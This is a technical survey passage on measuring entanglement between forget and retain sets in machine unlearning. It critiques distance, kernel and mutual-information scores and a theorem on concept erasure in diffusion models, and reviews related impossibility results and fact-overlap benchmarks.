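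### Separate sets with a high score

ES can be high even when the sets don't overlap. For example, if the retain points are at −1 and +1 and both forget points are at 0, simply checking whether a value is within half a unit of zero separates the sets perfectly. But both means are 0, so the denominator of ES is zero while V_R is 1, and ES is infinite.

This could easily happen in a language model. If the retain set contains history and mathematics, and biology lies between them in the representation space, its mean may fall among the representations of biology even though no retained text is nearby.

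The CIFAR experiment has a somewhat similar structure. Each of the three forget sets was a block from a ranking by distance from the centre, so a rule based on that distance separates the forgotten images from the retained ones exactly. Images just inside and just outside the block may still be close neighbours, and the proposed explanation predicts damage when they are. But ES compares the means, which were very close together in all three cases, and doesn't measure how close neighbours are. With 3,000 images forgotten out of 45,000, an ES of 310 corresponds to a distance between the means of about 9% of the combined spread (the square root of V_F + V_R), and an ES of 1,612 to about 4%.

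The relative sizes of the sets matter as well. Let p be the share of all examples that belong to the forget set. The overall mean μ lies closer to the mean of the larger set, and

ES = 2(V_F + V_R) / [(p² + (1 − p)²) · Δ²].

If the spreads and the distance Δ stay fixed, ES is twice as high for two sets of equal size as for a tiny forget set and a huge retain set. It is about 1.75 times as high for equal sets as for sets at the CIFAR proportions, where p is 1/15. A developer who shrinks the retain set to save computation would therefore raise the score without changing the model or the position of either subject.

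Measuring distance in a language model requires further choices. An image classifier computes one vector per image in the layer just before its output. A language model has dozens of layers and computes a vector for every token at each of them, so the researcher must pick a layer and decide how to combine the token vectors, perhaps by averaging them or by keeping only the last. The choice of layer matters because two subjects may be far apart in one layer and close together in another.

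ES also depends on the relative scale of the representation's directions. Shifting, rotating or uniformly enlarging all the vectors leaves ES unchanged, but stretching them along one direction changes it. Suppose two equal-sized sets of representations have two coordinates. On the first coordinate, their means are 2 apart and neither set has any spread. On the second, their means are the same and each set has a variance of 1. Then ES = 4 × 2 / 4 = 2. If the model stored the second coordinate at ten times the scale and the next layer divided it by ten, the model's answers would be identical, but each variance would be 100 and ES would be 200.

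Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing distances would remove this problem. It would not help with the points at −1, 0 and +1, because rescaling cannot make equal means differ.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Zhao and colleagues checked ES against another measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can detect differences between two sets even when their means are equal. It relies on a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity that equals 1 when x and y are the same point and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is

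MMD² = average k(f, f′) + average k(r, r′) − 2 · average k(f, r),

where f and f′ range over the forget set and r and r′ over the retain set. If points are as similar to the other set as to their own, MMD is zero. Higher values mean more separation, so MMD should fall as ES rises.

With the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²), forget points at 0 and retain points at −1 and +1, the average similarity is 1 within the forget set, about 0.51 within the retain set and about 0.37 between them. MMD² is then 1 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.37, or about 0.77, so it distinguishes the two sets even though both have mean 0.

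MMD² depends on the width of the kernel. With a kernel ten times as wide, all four points are nearly identical under the kernel, and MMD² falls to about 0.0003. With a very narrow kernel, each point is similar only to itself, so the between-set term vanishes and MMD² is 1/|F| + 1/|R| for any two sets of distinct points, however far apart they are.

On CIFAR-10, MMD fell as ES rose, as hoped, from 0.052 for the low-ES set to 0.041 for the medium set and 0.028 for the high set. On CIFAR-100, ES quadrupled while MMD fell only from 0.018927 to 0.018914. Zhao and colleagues correctly count this as a negative correlation, but a change of less than 0.1% provides little support.

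A narrow kernel is a likely explanation. With 3,000 forgotten and 42,000 retained images, a much too narrow kernel would give a value of √(1/3,000 + 1/42,000), or about 0.01890, and the three reported values are within 0.2% of this. If the kernel is the cause, the CIFAR-100 figures mainly reflect the sizes of the two sets and can neither confirm nor contradict ES.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to rearrange one set of points into the other. For two sets of equal size,

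W_p = (average of ‖f − matched r‖^p)^(1/p), with the matching that makes this smallest.

Computing the Wasserstein distance between representations means matching each forget vector with a retain vector, rather than comparing two sorted lists as with the losses earlier. In the example with the forget points at 0 and the retain points at −1 and +1, each point has to move one unit, so the distance is 1 for every p. The distance doesn't require a kernel, but it does depend on scale, so doubling all the activations doubles it.

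The average distance that points must move to turn one set into the other can mislead as a measure of entanglement. Suppose nine tenths of the forget and retain points coincide, and the remaining tenth of the retain points lie 100 units from the remaining forget points. The average move is 10 units. For two tight clusters one unit apart, it is only 1. If a larger distance meant less entanglement, the sets that share 90% of their points would count as less entangled than the clusters that share none.

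In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) compared a Wasserstein score with a variance score on image classifiers. Their variance score is ES without the factor of ½ in the denominator, so its values are half as large. They were testing whether sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which steers training towards parameter values where small changes barely raise the loss, produces less entangled models than ordinary gradient descent. The table gives averages over three forget sets with different levels of memorization. Sharp MinMax, their own algorithm, uses separate groups of parameters for forgetting and retaining.

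| Stage | Variance score, ordinary | Variance score, SAM | Wasserstein score, ordinary | Wasserstein score, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 52.72 | 48.97 | 63.00 | 59.15 |
| After gradient difference | 26.05 | 26.58 | 53.45 | 52.39 |
| After Sharp MinMax | 25.75 | 23.06 | 53.86 | 52.71 |

The variance score favoured SAM in two of the three rows, but in only one when Tang and Khanna calculated it within each class of images and averaged the results. They concluded that it couldn't distinguish between the two training methods. The Wasserstein score was lower for SAM in every average, both overall and by class, and in all but two of the 18 comparisons for individual forget sets, where the exceptions were small. They took this to mean that SAM models are less entangled.

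It is unclear whether a lower Wasserstein score means less entanglement. Tang and Khanna describe the score as the work needed to move one distribution onto the other, and they treat lower values as less entanglement. But if the score is a plain Wasserstein distance, its lower values for the SAM models mean that the forget and retain sets are closer together, which is the opposite of their conclusion. The score may include a normalization that reverses its direction. Their plots of the representations suggest that unlearning pushed the forgotten images away from the retained ones in the same class. A plain distance would normally rise in that case, but the score fell. Such plots distort distances, so they don't settle the matter. Until the direction is clear, the study is better evidence that two reasonable measures can disagree than that SAM reduces entanglement.

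Another problem with scores based on means is that they depend on how the examples are grouped. For the ordinary model before unlearning, the variance score fell from 52.72 to 3.91 when calculated within classes. A forget set with images of many classes tends to have much the same mean as the retain set, because averaging cancels the differences between classes. The same could happen in a language model with a forget set that covers many topics. Anyone reporting ES would need to say how finely they divided the examples before comparing them.

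The scale problem is worse than it appears from the CIFAR scores alone. For forget sets chosen by memorization, ordinarily trained models had overall scores of 30 to 95 before unlearning, or about 61 to 191 after restoring the factor of ½. Zhao and colleagues reported scores in the tens of thousands for sets chosen in the same way.

### Mutual information

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, brought a different measure to language models. They define the degree of entanglement at a layer as the mutual information between the activations of the forget set and those of the retain set:

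I(F; R) = H(F) + H(R) − H(F, R).

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is, and H(F, R) is the entropy of F and R together. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A person's height and weight have positive mutual information, since tall people tend to be heavier.

The example works because each height is paired with a weight. Forget and retain activations come from separate texts, such as a passage about viruses and a passage about the French Revolution, and nothing determines which retain passage belongs with which forget passage. Hu and colleagues write the joint entropy in terms of a joint probability density p(F, R), but their description gives no rule for forming the pairs.

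The rule for pairing forget activations with retain activations can determine the mutual information between them. Suppose each set contains two activations, 0 and 1. Pairing 0 with 0 and 1 with 1 gives mutual information of log 2, or about 0.69, because each value reveals the other. Pairing every forget activation with every retain activation gives zero, even though the two sets have not changed.

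If the researcher draws forget and retain texts independently, which is the natural assumption for separate collections, the true mutual information is zero at every layer, however much the sets overlap. Any positive estimate would then come from chance or from the estimation method. The calculation may instead pool the two sets and use the entropy of the mixture as H(F, R). For equal-sized sets, the estimate would then be the average of H(F) and H(R), minus a term between 0 and log 2 that grows as the sets become easier to distinguish. This quantity would not be mutual information, and although it responds to overlap, it could vary much more with how spread out the activations are at each layer.

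To estimate mutual information, Hu and colleagues first reduce the activations, which have thousands of dimensions, to the directions that account for at least 95% of the variance. They then approximate the probability densities by placing a smooth bump around each sample. True mutual information doesn't change when either set of activations is stretched or transformed in any other reversible way, which would be an advantage over ES. But discarding the directions with little variance loses this advantage, because stretching the activations along a direction can change whether the method keeps that direction.

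FALCON uses the measure to choose which layer to unlearn at. It calculates the measure for each layer, adds a term for the overlap between subjects within the forget set, and picks the layer with the lowest total. Hu and colleagues tried this on three language models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, with hazardous biology and cybersecurity as the forget sets and Wikipedia text as the retain set. The values were generally lower in the earlier layers.

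As a check, they compared gradients in Mistral-7B at the layers with the lowest and highest values. At the lowest, the cosine between the gradients of the forgetting and retaining objectives stayed close to zero. At the highest, it fluctuated widely and was often negative, meaning the objectives conflicted. This is useful evidence that the value reflects something about the model. But the two layers also differ in depth, which might explain the contrast, and gradient conflict is another candidate measure of entanglement rather than a measure of the damage from unlearning.

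FALCON reduced Yi-6B-Chat's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 65.4% to 27.7%, while average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 61.9% to 60.3%. The method also changes the training objective and projects conflicting gradients, so these results don't show that the choice of layer helped. Hu and colleagues removed several components in turn, but they didn't test the choice of layer this way.

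Accuracy fell much more in adjacent subjects than on MMLU as a whole. It dropped from 47% to 31% in virology, from 78% to 68% in high-school biology and from 67% to 58% in professional medicine. In computer security it dropped from 72% to 23%, about the level of random guessing among four answers. The measure compared the forget sets with general Wikipedia text, so a low value did not imply small losses in virology or medicine. Predicting those losses would require calculating the measure with texts on those subjects as the retain set.

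### Weighting each example by similarity

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning*, use entanglement to decide how hard to push on each example in the forget set. Their method, EAGLE, averages the token representations of each forget example to get a vector E_i, and averages over all retained examples to get a single vector E_R. The weight of example i comes from

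a_i = exp(−cos(E_i, E_R)), and

w_i = exp(k · a_i) / Σ exp(k · a_j),

where the sum runs over the examples in the batch and k controls how unequal the weights are. Suppose a batch has two examples, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.3. With k = 1, their weights are 0.42 and 0.58. With k = 5, they are 0.16 and 0.84. The example that resembles the retain set less gets the stronger push.

The justification depends on the retraining standard. If a forgotten fact closely resembles retained ones, a model retrained without it would probably still do well on it, so unlearning should leave it mostly alone. ES rests on a different idea, that similarity makes unlearning harder. The two ideas are compatible, but Liu and colleagues don't distinguish them. One passage suggests that entangled examples may need more effort to forget, and a discussion of the results describes the weights as amplifying highly entangled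 tokens, although the formula reduces the weight of those tokens.

Using a single average for the retain set saves computation but brings back a weakness of ES. Suppose the retained vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their mean is (0.5, 0.5). A forget vector of (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 1 with this mean, even though it matches neither retained vector. The similarity is only 0.71 for a forget vector of (1, 0), which duplicates a retained vector. EAGLE would therefore unlearn the duplicate more strongly.

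Liu and colleagues tested the weights alone with gradient ascent on TOFU, using Phi-1.5. The weights raised model utility by between 2% and 5% compared with equal weights, from 0.415 to 0.422 when the model had to forget 1% of TOFU's authors, from 0.408 to 0.416 at 5% and from 0.388 to 0.406 at 10%. They also raised TOFU's forget quality, a p-value that is close to 1 when a statistical test finds little difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one. But at 5% and 10%, forget quality remained near 0.0001 or below, so the unlearned models were still easy to distinguish from retrained ones.

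The weights performed less well in a separate experiment on 5% of the authors. They brought the loss on the forget set closer to the retrained model's but raised the loss on the retain set. A second component, the proxy constraint, reversed much of that increase. It uses another language model to write answers that a model without the knowledge might give, and penalizes unlearning that departs from them.

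The largest gains came from using the two components together. Adding both to NPO with training on the retain set raised forget quality from 0.09 to 0.79 and utility from 0.416 to 0.426 when Phi-1.5 unlearned 5% of the authors. On MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and the Harry Potter books, the full method with the same algorithm raised a score for retained knowledge from 37 to 46 on the news but lowered it from 44 to 34 on the books. Similarity to the retain set is evidently a useful guide to how much to forget in some settings, but these experiments don't show that it measures how much unlearning will damage other knowledge.

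### The measures under the four tests

All five measures are available before unlearning, but they do less well on the other tests.

| Measure | Further choices it needs | Are values comparable across models? | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES | Layer, size of each set | No | Closeness to retraining, on image classifiers |
| MMD | Layer, kernel width | Only with matching kernels and scales | ES, on image classifiers |
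| Wasserstein | Layer, exponent p | No, since it changes with scale | The variance score, on image classifiers |
| Mutual information | Layer, pairing rule, density estimate | Not established | Gradient conflict at two layers of a language model |
| EAGLE weights | Token averaging, k | No, since they are relative to a batch | Unlearning results on language models |

In these studies, only the last two measures have evidence from language models, and neither study tested whether its measure predicts damage to a particular subject. Later experiments have applied representation scores to language models trained for that purpose. Among the studies discussed earlier that linked shorter distances to larger effects on other knowledge, Su and colleagues took their vectors from a separate embedding model, while *What Should LLMs Forget* used the language model's own representations. The latter study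 also measured the distance for each retained example, which avoids the problem of coinciding means.

ES, MMD, Wasserstein distance and mutual information are also symmetric in the forget and retain sets, so the score for biology and medicine is the same whichever one the developer removes. Since the damage can differ depending on which subject is removed, such a score can at best predict that removing either subject puts the other at risk, not which removal would do more harm.

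## A proved limit on erasing overlapping concepts

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem that overlap between concepts makes some damage unavoidable, whatever the unlearning algorithm. This is a stronger claim than overlap scores can support, since they can at best be shown to correlate with damage. The theorem concerns diffusion models, which generate images, not language models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by a text prompt. A model that has unlearned "horse" should no longer draw horses but should still draw everything else.

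### The coefficient and the bound

Let Φ(p) be the vector of activations that prompt p produces at one chosen layer and step, averaged over the positions in the image. The theorem uses five definitions.

- The activation region of a concept is the set of vectors Φ(p) for all prompts whose image contains the concept. An oracle, meaning an idealized judge, decides which images do.
- The widened region also includes every point within a distance ρ of the activation region.
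- The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the target's widened region, by volume, that the widened regions of other concepts also occupy.
- Erasure is ε-robust if no prompt produces an image of the target with a probability above ε. This covers indirect prompts, such as one about a jockey at a racetrack.
- The edited model achieves γ-preservation if the activations for prompts about other concepts move by less than γ on average. Every other concept has equal weight in this average.

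Suppose activations were points on a line, with horse's widened region running from 0 to 10 and donkey's from 6 to 26. The regions overlap by 4, so κ is 0.4 for horse and 0.2 for donkey. Unlike the entanglement score, κ depends on which concept the developer wants to remove.

The theorem gives a lower limit on the movement:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

The result has two stated assumptions. The first is smoothness, which means that the probability that an image contains a concept changes by at most L per unit of distance between activations. This must hold both between different prompts and between the original and edited models. The second is that erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least a distance Δ.

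For horse, Wang and colleagues estimate κ at 0.81. They estimate L at about 0.174 by varying prompts in the original model. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.81 × 0.95/0.174, or about 4.4 units of activation distance. For castle, with an estimated κ of 0.27, the limit is about 1.5. If κ is above zero, γ cannot be zero when erasure is perfect (ε = 0).

### Checking the proof

The proof begins with a prompt that always produced a horse before erasure. After erasure, the prompt may produce a horse with probability at most ε, so the probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε. By smoothness, the prompt's activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L, which is about 5.5 units with the same numbers. The second assumption therefore adds little, because smoothness already guarantees a minimum displacement.

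This step treats every prompt in the region as one that always produced the target. But a prompt can be in the region because one sampled image contained a horse, even if the prompt produces horses only 30% of the time. Reducing that rate to 5% requires moving only about 1.4 units.

The smoothness assumption also excludes some ways of erasing a concept. For example, a filter that blanks any finished image containing a horse lowers the probability of a horse from 1 to 0 without changing the activations, so no finite L satisfies the assumption. The theorem therefore covers only mechanisms that meet this condition, although Wang and colleagues say it covers any unlearning mechanism. They checked smoothness across prompts in the original model, but the proof needs it to hold between the original and edited models.

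The next step extends the minimum displacement from the region to the widened region "by continuity". Nothing in the assumptions says that nearby activations must move together. Smoothness does give a weaker result, though. A prompt whose activation lies within ρ of one that always produced a horse must itself have produced a horse with a probability of at least 1 − Lρ. Reducing that to ε requires a movement of at least

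(1 − ε)/L − ρ.

The widening radius has to be subtracted, and the guarantee disappears if ρ is large enough.

The last step, which turns κ into an average over prompts, is the weakest part of the proof. κ is a share of the target's region, but γ averages over prompts about other concepts. In the example on a line, the overlap covers 40% of horse's region but only 20% of donkey's. If donkey prompts were spread evenly over their region, 20% of them would fall in the overlap. The proof requires at least 40%, which follows from an extra assumption, "mass-volume regularity", that appears only in the appendix.

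The gap widens when there are many concepts. Wang and colleagues classify images using a vocabulary of 65 concepts and find seven neighbours for horse: pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra and mule. They argue that overlap with anything else is negligible. Even if every prompt about those seven concepts landed in the overlap, the average across the 64 other concepts would be only about 11%, while the proof assumes at least 81%.

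A repaired version replaces κ with q, the share of prompts about other concepts whose activations fall in the target's widened region:

γ ≥ q · [(1 − ε)/L − ρ].

This limit follows from smoothness alone, as long as the prompts that define the target's region always produced the target. It is a real limit when both factors are positive. The bracket is positive only if 1 − Lρ > ε, which means that the prompts counted in q already produced the target more often than the erasure allows. The unavoidable movement therefore concerns prompts that used to produce horses, whatever concept they named.

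A limit based on directions avoids the conversion from volumes. For the linear erasers discussed earlier, Cai and colleagues give the exact minimum cost to retained classes as

Σ cos²θᵢ · eᵢ.

Here θᵢ is the angle between a direction that separates the forgotten classes and the closest matching direction that the classifier uses for retained ones, and eᵢ measures how strongly the classifier uses that matching direction. The damage is the average squared change in the retained classes' output scores. One direction at 60 degrees with e = 8 causes damage of 0.25 × 8 = 2, while a direction at right angles causes none. Unlike γ, this damage is a change in outputs, though the formula applies only to classifiers.

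### Estimating κ

Nobody can directly compute the volume of these regions, so Wang and colleagues ran 50 prompts for each concept in Stable Diffusion v1.4, changing only the concept word in a shared set of templates. Their estimate for horse is the share of horse activations that lie within a set radius of at least one activation from a neighbouring concept. The radius is the median cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between pairs of horse activations.

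They describe the estimate as a lower bound on κ, but it can be far higher than the share of volume that overlaps. Suppose two concepts have one activation each, exactly ρ apart. Each activation is within the radius of the other, so the estimate is 1. The widened regions are two balls of radius ρ, which in 100 dimensions share less than a millionth of their volume, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. The estimate is still a reasonable measure of how often activations have close neighbours from other concepts, but it isn't the quantity in the theorem.

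The estimate also depends on the layer and step at which it is measured. Across six layers, the estimate for castle ranges from 0.00 to 0.39 and for cat from 0.36 to 0.78. At the middle layer, castle's value is 0.77 at step 10 of 50, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. Wang and colleagues rely on the ranking of concepts instead of the absolute values, and the ranking is fairly stable, although castle ranks above cat at one layer.

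In one stability check, they report that castle's estimate stays at 0.27 when a stricter threshold leaves it with a single neighbour. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, in which each of castle's six usual neighbours covers only 5% to 12% of its activations. One of them alone should give at most 0.12.

### Evidence from image models

Wang and colleagues applied thirteen erasure methods to five targets and used a separate classifier to label the resulting images. They measured erasure as the share of images generated from prompts naming the target that the classifier did not label as the target. They measured neighbour preservation as the classifier's accuracy on images of neighbouring concepts, expressed as a percentage of its accuracy on the original model's images.

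Averaged over the five targets, none of the thirteen methods scored both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on neighbour preservation. UCE, which edits weights with a formula instead of training, scored 80.6 on erasure and 88.6 on preservation. TRUST, which fine-tunes only selected parts of the model, scored 94.2 and 76.4. STEREO, which searches for inputs that bring the target back and then suppresses all of them, scored 99.8 and 18.0. These results are consistent with an unavoidable trade-off but don't prove one, because an untested method might pass both thresholds.

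Some targets were easier. One method scored 98 on both measures for castle. Among the combinations reported separately, only those for castle and snake, the two targets with the lowest estimated κ, scored above both thresholds. Such a pattern would be useful to a developer because estimating κ requires only the original model.

The table compares STEREO with ESD, which fine-tunes the model to steer away from the target's name. "Shift" is the average distance that activations moved for prompts about neighbours.

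| Target | Estimated κ | STEREO: neighbours preserved | STEREO: shift | ESD: neighbours preserved | ESD: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96 | 75.9 | 83.03 | 128.4 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60 | 234.2 | 87.35 | 194.8 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71 | 233.4 | 81.12 | 213.6 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75 | 240.9 | 58.02 | 221.0 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81 | 257.0 | 93.51 | 235.4 |

Under STEREO, preservation falls steadily as the estimated κ rises. This pattern doesn't hold under ESD, where the neighbours of dog, the most entangled target, are the best preserved. But ESD also erased dog less thoroughly, scoring 75 on erasure against STEREO's 100, so the result doesn't contradict a trade-off between erasure and preservation.

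Even so, the last row shows that γ does not measure lost performance. ESD moved the activations for dog's neighbours almost as far as STEREO did, but the model kept 94% of its accuracy on them after ESD and only 2% after STEREO. The theorem allows this because smoothness limits how much an image can change per unit of movement but does not require any change. For example, if an edit rotated every activation and the next layer reversed the rotation, γ would be large but the images would stay the same.

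To test the formula, Wang and colleagues also calculate the value of L that would put STEREO exactly at the limit for each target. They get between 0.0032 and 0.0035 every time, and take this consistency as a sign that STEREO operates at the limit. However, the calculation combines κ from the middle layer with shifts from a later one, while the theorem requires both from the same layer. With their estimates of κ for the later layer, L varies much more, from about 0.0015 for cat to 0.0050 for castle.

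With another method, AdvUnlearn, neither direct nor indirect prompts produced any images labelled "cat", and the activations shifted less than half as far as with STEREO. Either STEREO moved the activations much further than it had to, or L differs between edited models, in which case the limit can't be calculated from the original model alone.

The general pattern partly recurs with other targets and models. Wang and colleagues added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, whose estimated κ rises from 0.37 to 0.83 in that order. Average preservation over four methods fell from 65.0 for snake to 58.8 for car, a much smaller change than STEREO showed on the first five targets. On SDXL, a newer model, the accuracy ESD preserved on neighbours fell as estimated κ rose, from 90.9% for cat to 85.0% for castle and 77.1% for dog. Castle's estimate was 0.72 on SDXL but 0.27 on the older model, so the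 estimates can't be compared across models. On FLUX, which has a different architecture, ESD preserved only 36% to 41% on neighbours but at least 95% on unrelated concepts. The damage was clearly selective, but a substitute estimate of κ was close to 1 even for an aeroplane and a teapot, so it couldn't explain why neighbours suffered more.

### Neighbours that are instances of the target

A mare is a horse, so successfully erasing horses from a model means it must not draw mares either. Yet in the experiments, mare is one of the seven neighbours to preserve. Mare alone gives horse an estimated κ of 0.78, and adding the other six raises it only to 0.81.

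For dog, all five neighbours are dogs: puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. STEREO's score of 1.81, the most extreme in the table, is close to what completely erasing dogs would require. This conflict doesn't appear in the scores because the classifier gives each image only one label, so a picture labelled "beagle" doesn't count as a dog. This is also how ESD could score 97.9 on erasing snakes while keeping 81% of the model's accuracy on cobras, pythons and other snakes.

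This could explain much of the apparent effect of κ. Instances of the target make up five of five neighbours for dog, four of five for bear, four of seven for horse, one of five for cat (leaving out wild species) and at most one of six for castle. The targets rank in the same order by this share as by estimated κ.

The additional targets help to separate the two explanations. All the neighbours of snake, fish and tree, and nearly all of car's, are instances of the target, yet the estimated κ varies widely across the four. STEREO's preservation scores were 25.1 for snake, 23.2 for fish, 26.6 for tree and 16.0 for car. Overlap may therefore matter beyond shared meaning, but its effect looks much weaker when the share of instances is roughly constant. Activations alone can't determine how much of a connected subject should be removed, because that depends on its content.

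### What a version for language models would need

Wang and colleagues suggest that similar trade-offs may arise in language models, given suitable definitions of concepts, activations and preservation, though all three are hard to define.

An oracle can look at a picture and decide whether it contains a horse, but for a language model, the oracle would have to decide whether the model knows a fact. Different tests of that knowledge can give different results, as Kaleem's probe and relearning tests did.

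A researcher would also have to define a region for a fact by deciding which prompts belong to it. A person's birthplace may come up in only a few kinds of questions, whereas "horse" appears in many kinds of pictures. Prompts about the person's career might produce vectors similar to those from prompts about the birthplace simply because both contain the same name.

Finally, the bound would have to be in terms of loss or accuracy to apply to collateral damage. That requires assuming that a given movement raises the loss by at least some amount, whereas smoothness only limits how much the loss can rise. That assumption would fail wherever later layers compensate for the movement.

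### Related theorems

There seems to be no proof yet that overlapping representations force a loss of other knowledge in an ordinary language model. The closest result comes from Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, and concerns models that answer questions about images as well as text. It bounds performance directly. Let f be the required fall in a score for the target knowledge. The score for other knowledge must then fall by at least

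μf²/(2K²) − bf/K.

K is the most that the target score can change per unit of movement in the parameters, so forgetting requires moving them by at least f/K. b limits how steeply the other score can rise at the start. The crucial assumption is that any change to the parameters leaves the other score below a straight-line forecast by at least μ/2 times the squared length of the change. With f = 1, K = 2, b = 0.02 and μ = 0.4, the other score falls by at least 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. The bound is positive only if b is less than μf/(2K), which is 0.1 here.

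Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about μ is strong and that the result is conditional. The assumption rules out every harmless direction, including the change to w2 alone in the earlier two-weight example, but real language models have such directions. For example, in a model that stores separate input and output vectors for each token, changing the input vector of a token that never occurs in the other questions or answers can't affect the score on them. The assumption fails for such a model at any μ above zero if the algorithm may change all the parameters.

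μ describes only the other knowledge, so it would be the same whichever subject the developer removed. When a developer removes biology and wants to keep medicine, μ is closer to a measure of how fragile medical knowledge is than of how strongly it is linked to biology.

Under the same proposition, going back to the model before fine-tuning removes the knowledge that fine-tuning added without damaging other knowledge. This guarantee covers only the knowledge that the earlier model already had. In TOFU, going back would also delete what the model knows about the retained authors, because it learned about them in the same round of training. Chew and colleagues found that fine-tuned knowledge usually disappeared faster than pre-trained knowledge under the same settings, but the speed of forgetting can differ without any difference in the damage to other knowledge.

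*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) assumes, but does not prove, a limit on how much a language model can forget. The limit becomes stricter as the forget and retain texts share more pairs of adjacent words, an overlap the paper measured at about 44% in one setting. It does not restrict how much else the model loses.

*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) comes closer to a result about representations, though it concerns knowledge editing. It derives an interference term that vanishes only if the vectors representing different facts are at right angles, and concludes that lossless editing is possible only in that case. That conclusion depends on the form of the update. Suppose a linear layer receives the vector (1, 0) for the edited fact and (0.6, 0.8) for another. An update that responds to inputs along (1, 0) affects both facts, but one that responds along (0.8, −0.6) changes the first without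 affecting the second. In a linear layer, interference is unavoidable only when the edited fact's vector is a linear combination of the vectors to be protected.

Two impossibility results about retraining don't require the forgotten and retained subjects to have anything in common. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) analyses linear models with more parameters than data. If two such models learned the same data in different orders, gradient ascent on the forget set never closes the gap between their weights. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) considers training sets that produce nearly the same model but would produce different models if retraining left out the forget set. An algorithm given only the trained model and the forget set can't determine which of those retrained models to imitate, unless the trained model has memorized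 enough of the remaining data.

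## Shared content in texts and links between facts

Comparing gradients, circuits or representations requires a trained model, but some definitions of entanglement need only the texts. Biology and medicine might count as entangled because articles on the two subjects state some of the same facts, or because a reader could work out a fact about one from facts about the other. A developer can check for both before training a model. But the result can't reflect differences in architecture or training method between models trained on the same texts.

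### Facts stated in both sets

Let K(F) be the set of facts that the forget set states, and K(R) the set of facts that the retain set states. The simplest measure of shared content is

overlap = |K(F) ∩ K(R)| / |K(F)|,

or the share of forget-set facts that also appear in the retain set. If the biology articles state 100 facts, the medical articles state 400, and 30 facts appear in both, the overlap is 0.30 for a developer who removes biology and 0.075 for one who removes medicine.

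Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *DUSK*, ask what should happen to facts like those 30. They derive their answer from the retraining standard. A model retrained without the biology articles would still read the shared facts in the medical ones, so an unlearned model should keep them. An earlier version of the paper, *DUSK* (2025), sets three requirements for an algorithm that has to remove one document:

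- keep the facts that other documents also state;
- remove the facts that only this document states;
- keep the facts that are unique to other documents.

Jeung and colleagues built documents that mix shared and unique facts, defined seven metrics and evaluated nine recent unlearning methods. The methods often removed the wording of the forgotten documents but had trouble separating shared facts from unique ones. They either erased facts that should have stayed or left some of the target knowledge in place.

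Shared facts can distort the collateral damage ratio ρ. Suppose one algorithm raises the loss by 1.0 on all 100 biology facts and by 0.3 on history, so that ρ for history is 0.3. A more careful algorithm raises the loss by the same amounts on history and on the 70 unique biology facts, but doesn't change it on the 30 shared ones. The average rise on the forget set falls to 0.7, and ρ goes up to 0.43. The more careful algorithm scores worse because damage to shared facts counts as successful forgetting in ρ.

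Unlearning doesn't always have to preserve a shared fact, though. If the biology articles state a fact fifty times and the medical articles mention it once, a model retrained without the biology articles might hardly know it, and the unlearned model then needn't know it any better. Counting a fact as shared after a single match ignores how often each set of articles states it.

### Shared facts in an existing benchmark

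*From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap in MUSE, the benchmark built from news articles and the Harry Potter books. Its tool, LUCID, converts the forget set and the retain set into knowledge graphs, in which every fact is a triple such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). LUCID drops any triple that appears in both graphs from the test. A language model then writes roughly four questions on each remaining fact.

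| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the forget set | 24,763 | 41,123 |
| Also in the retain set | 7,851 (31.7%) | 13,869 (33.7%) |
| Only in the forget set | 16,912 | 27,254 |
| Questions on these facts | 69,609 | 111,855 |

The retain set therefore also contained about a third of the facts in each forget set. These figures are estimates. Jiang and colleagues checked 100 passages from each collection by hand and found that only 76% of the facts extracted from the news and 61% of those from the books were accurate. Exact matching also misses a fact if the two sets express it differently, and it can match triples that mean different things in context.

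The overlap would probably be larger if measured across all of the model's training data. Llama-2-7B, the model in these tests, was presumably trained on web pages about Harry Potter before it was trained on the benchmark. Those pages also belong to the retain set under its formal definition.

Jiang and colleagues tested four unlearned models on the news questions with and without the shared facts. Leaving these facts out lowered the average ROUGE score, which measures shared wording with the correct answer, from 0.24–0.28 to 0.20–0.22. The shared facts had inflated this score by 19.7% to 26.1%, and a second score, which checks whether the answer agrees with the correct one in meaning, by 32.4% to 35.2%.

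This inflation should make unlearning look less effective than it is, because a higher score on forget-set questions suggests that the model has forgotten less. That fits Jiang and colleagues' main argument that current tests penalize models for keeping knowledge they were supposed to keep. In one passage, however, they write that the inflation may make unlearning look more effective than it is.

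They also report that the number of questions the models still answered fell by 71% to 73% under the stricter of two criteria. Much of this fall occurred because the test shrank from 126,224 questions to 69,609. The success rate, which is more informative, fell from about 14% to 7% for one of the models. If the smaller test is the larger one with the questions on shared facts removed, that model answered about 24% of the removed questions, more than three times its rate on the rest.

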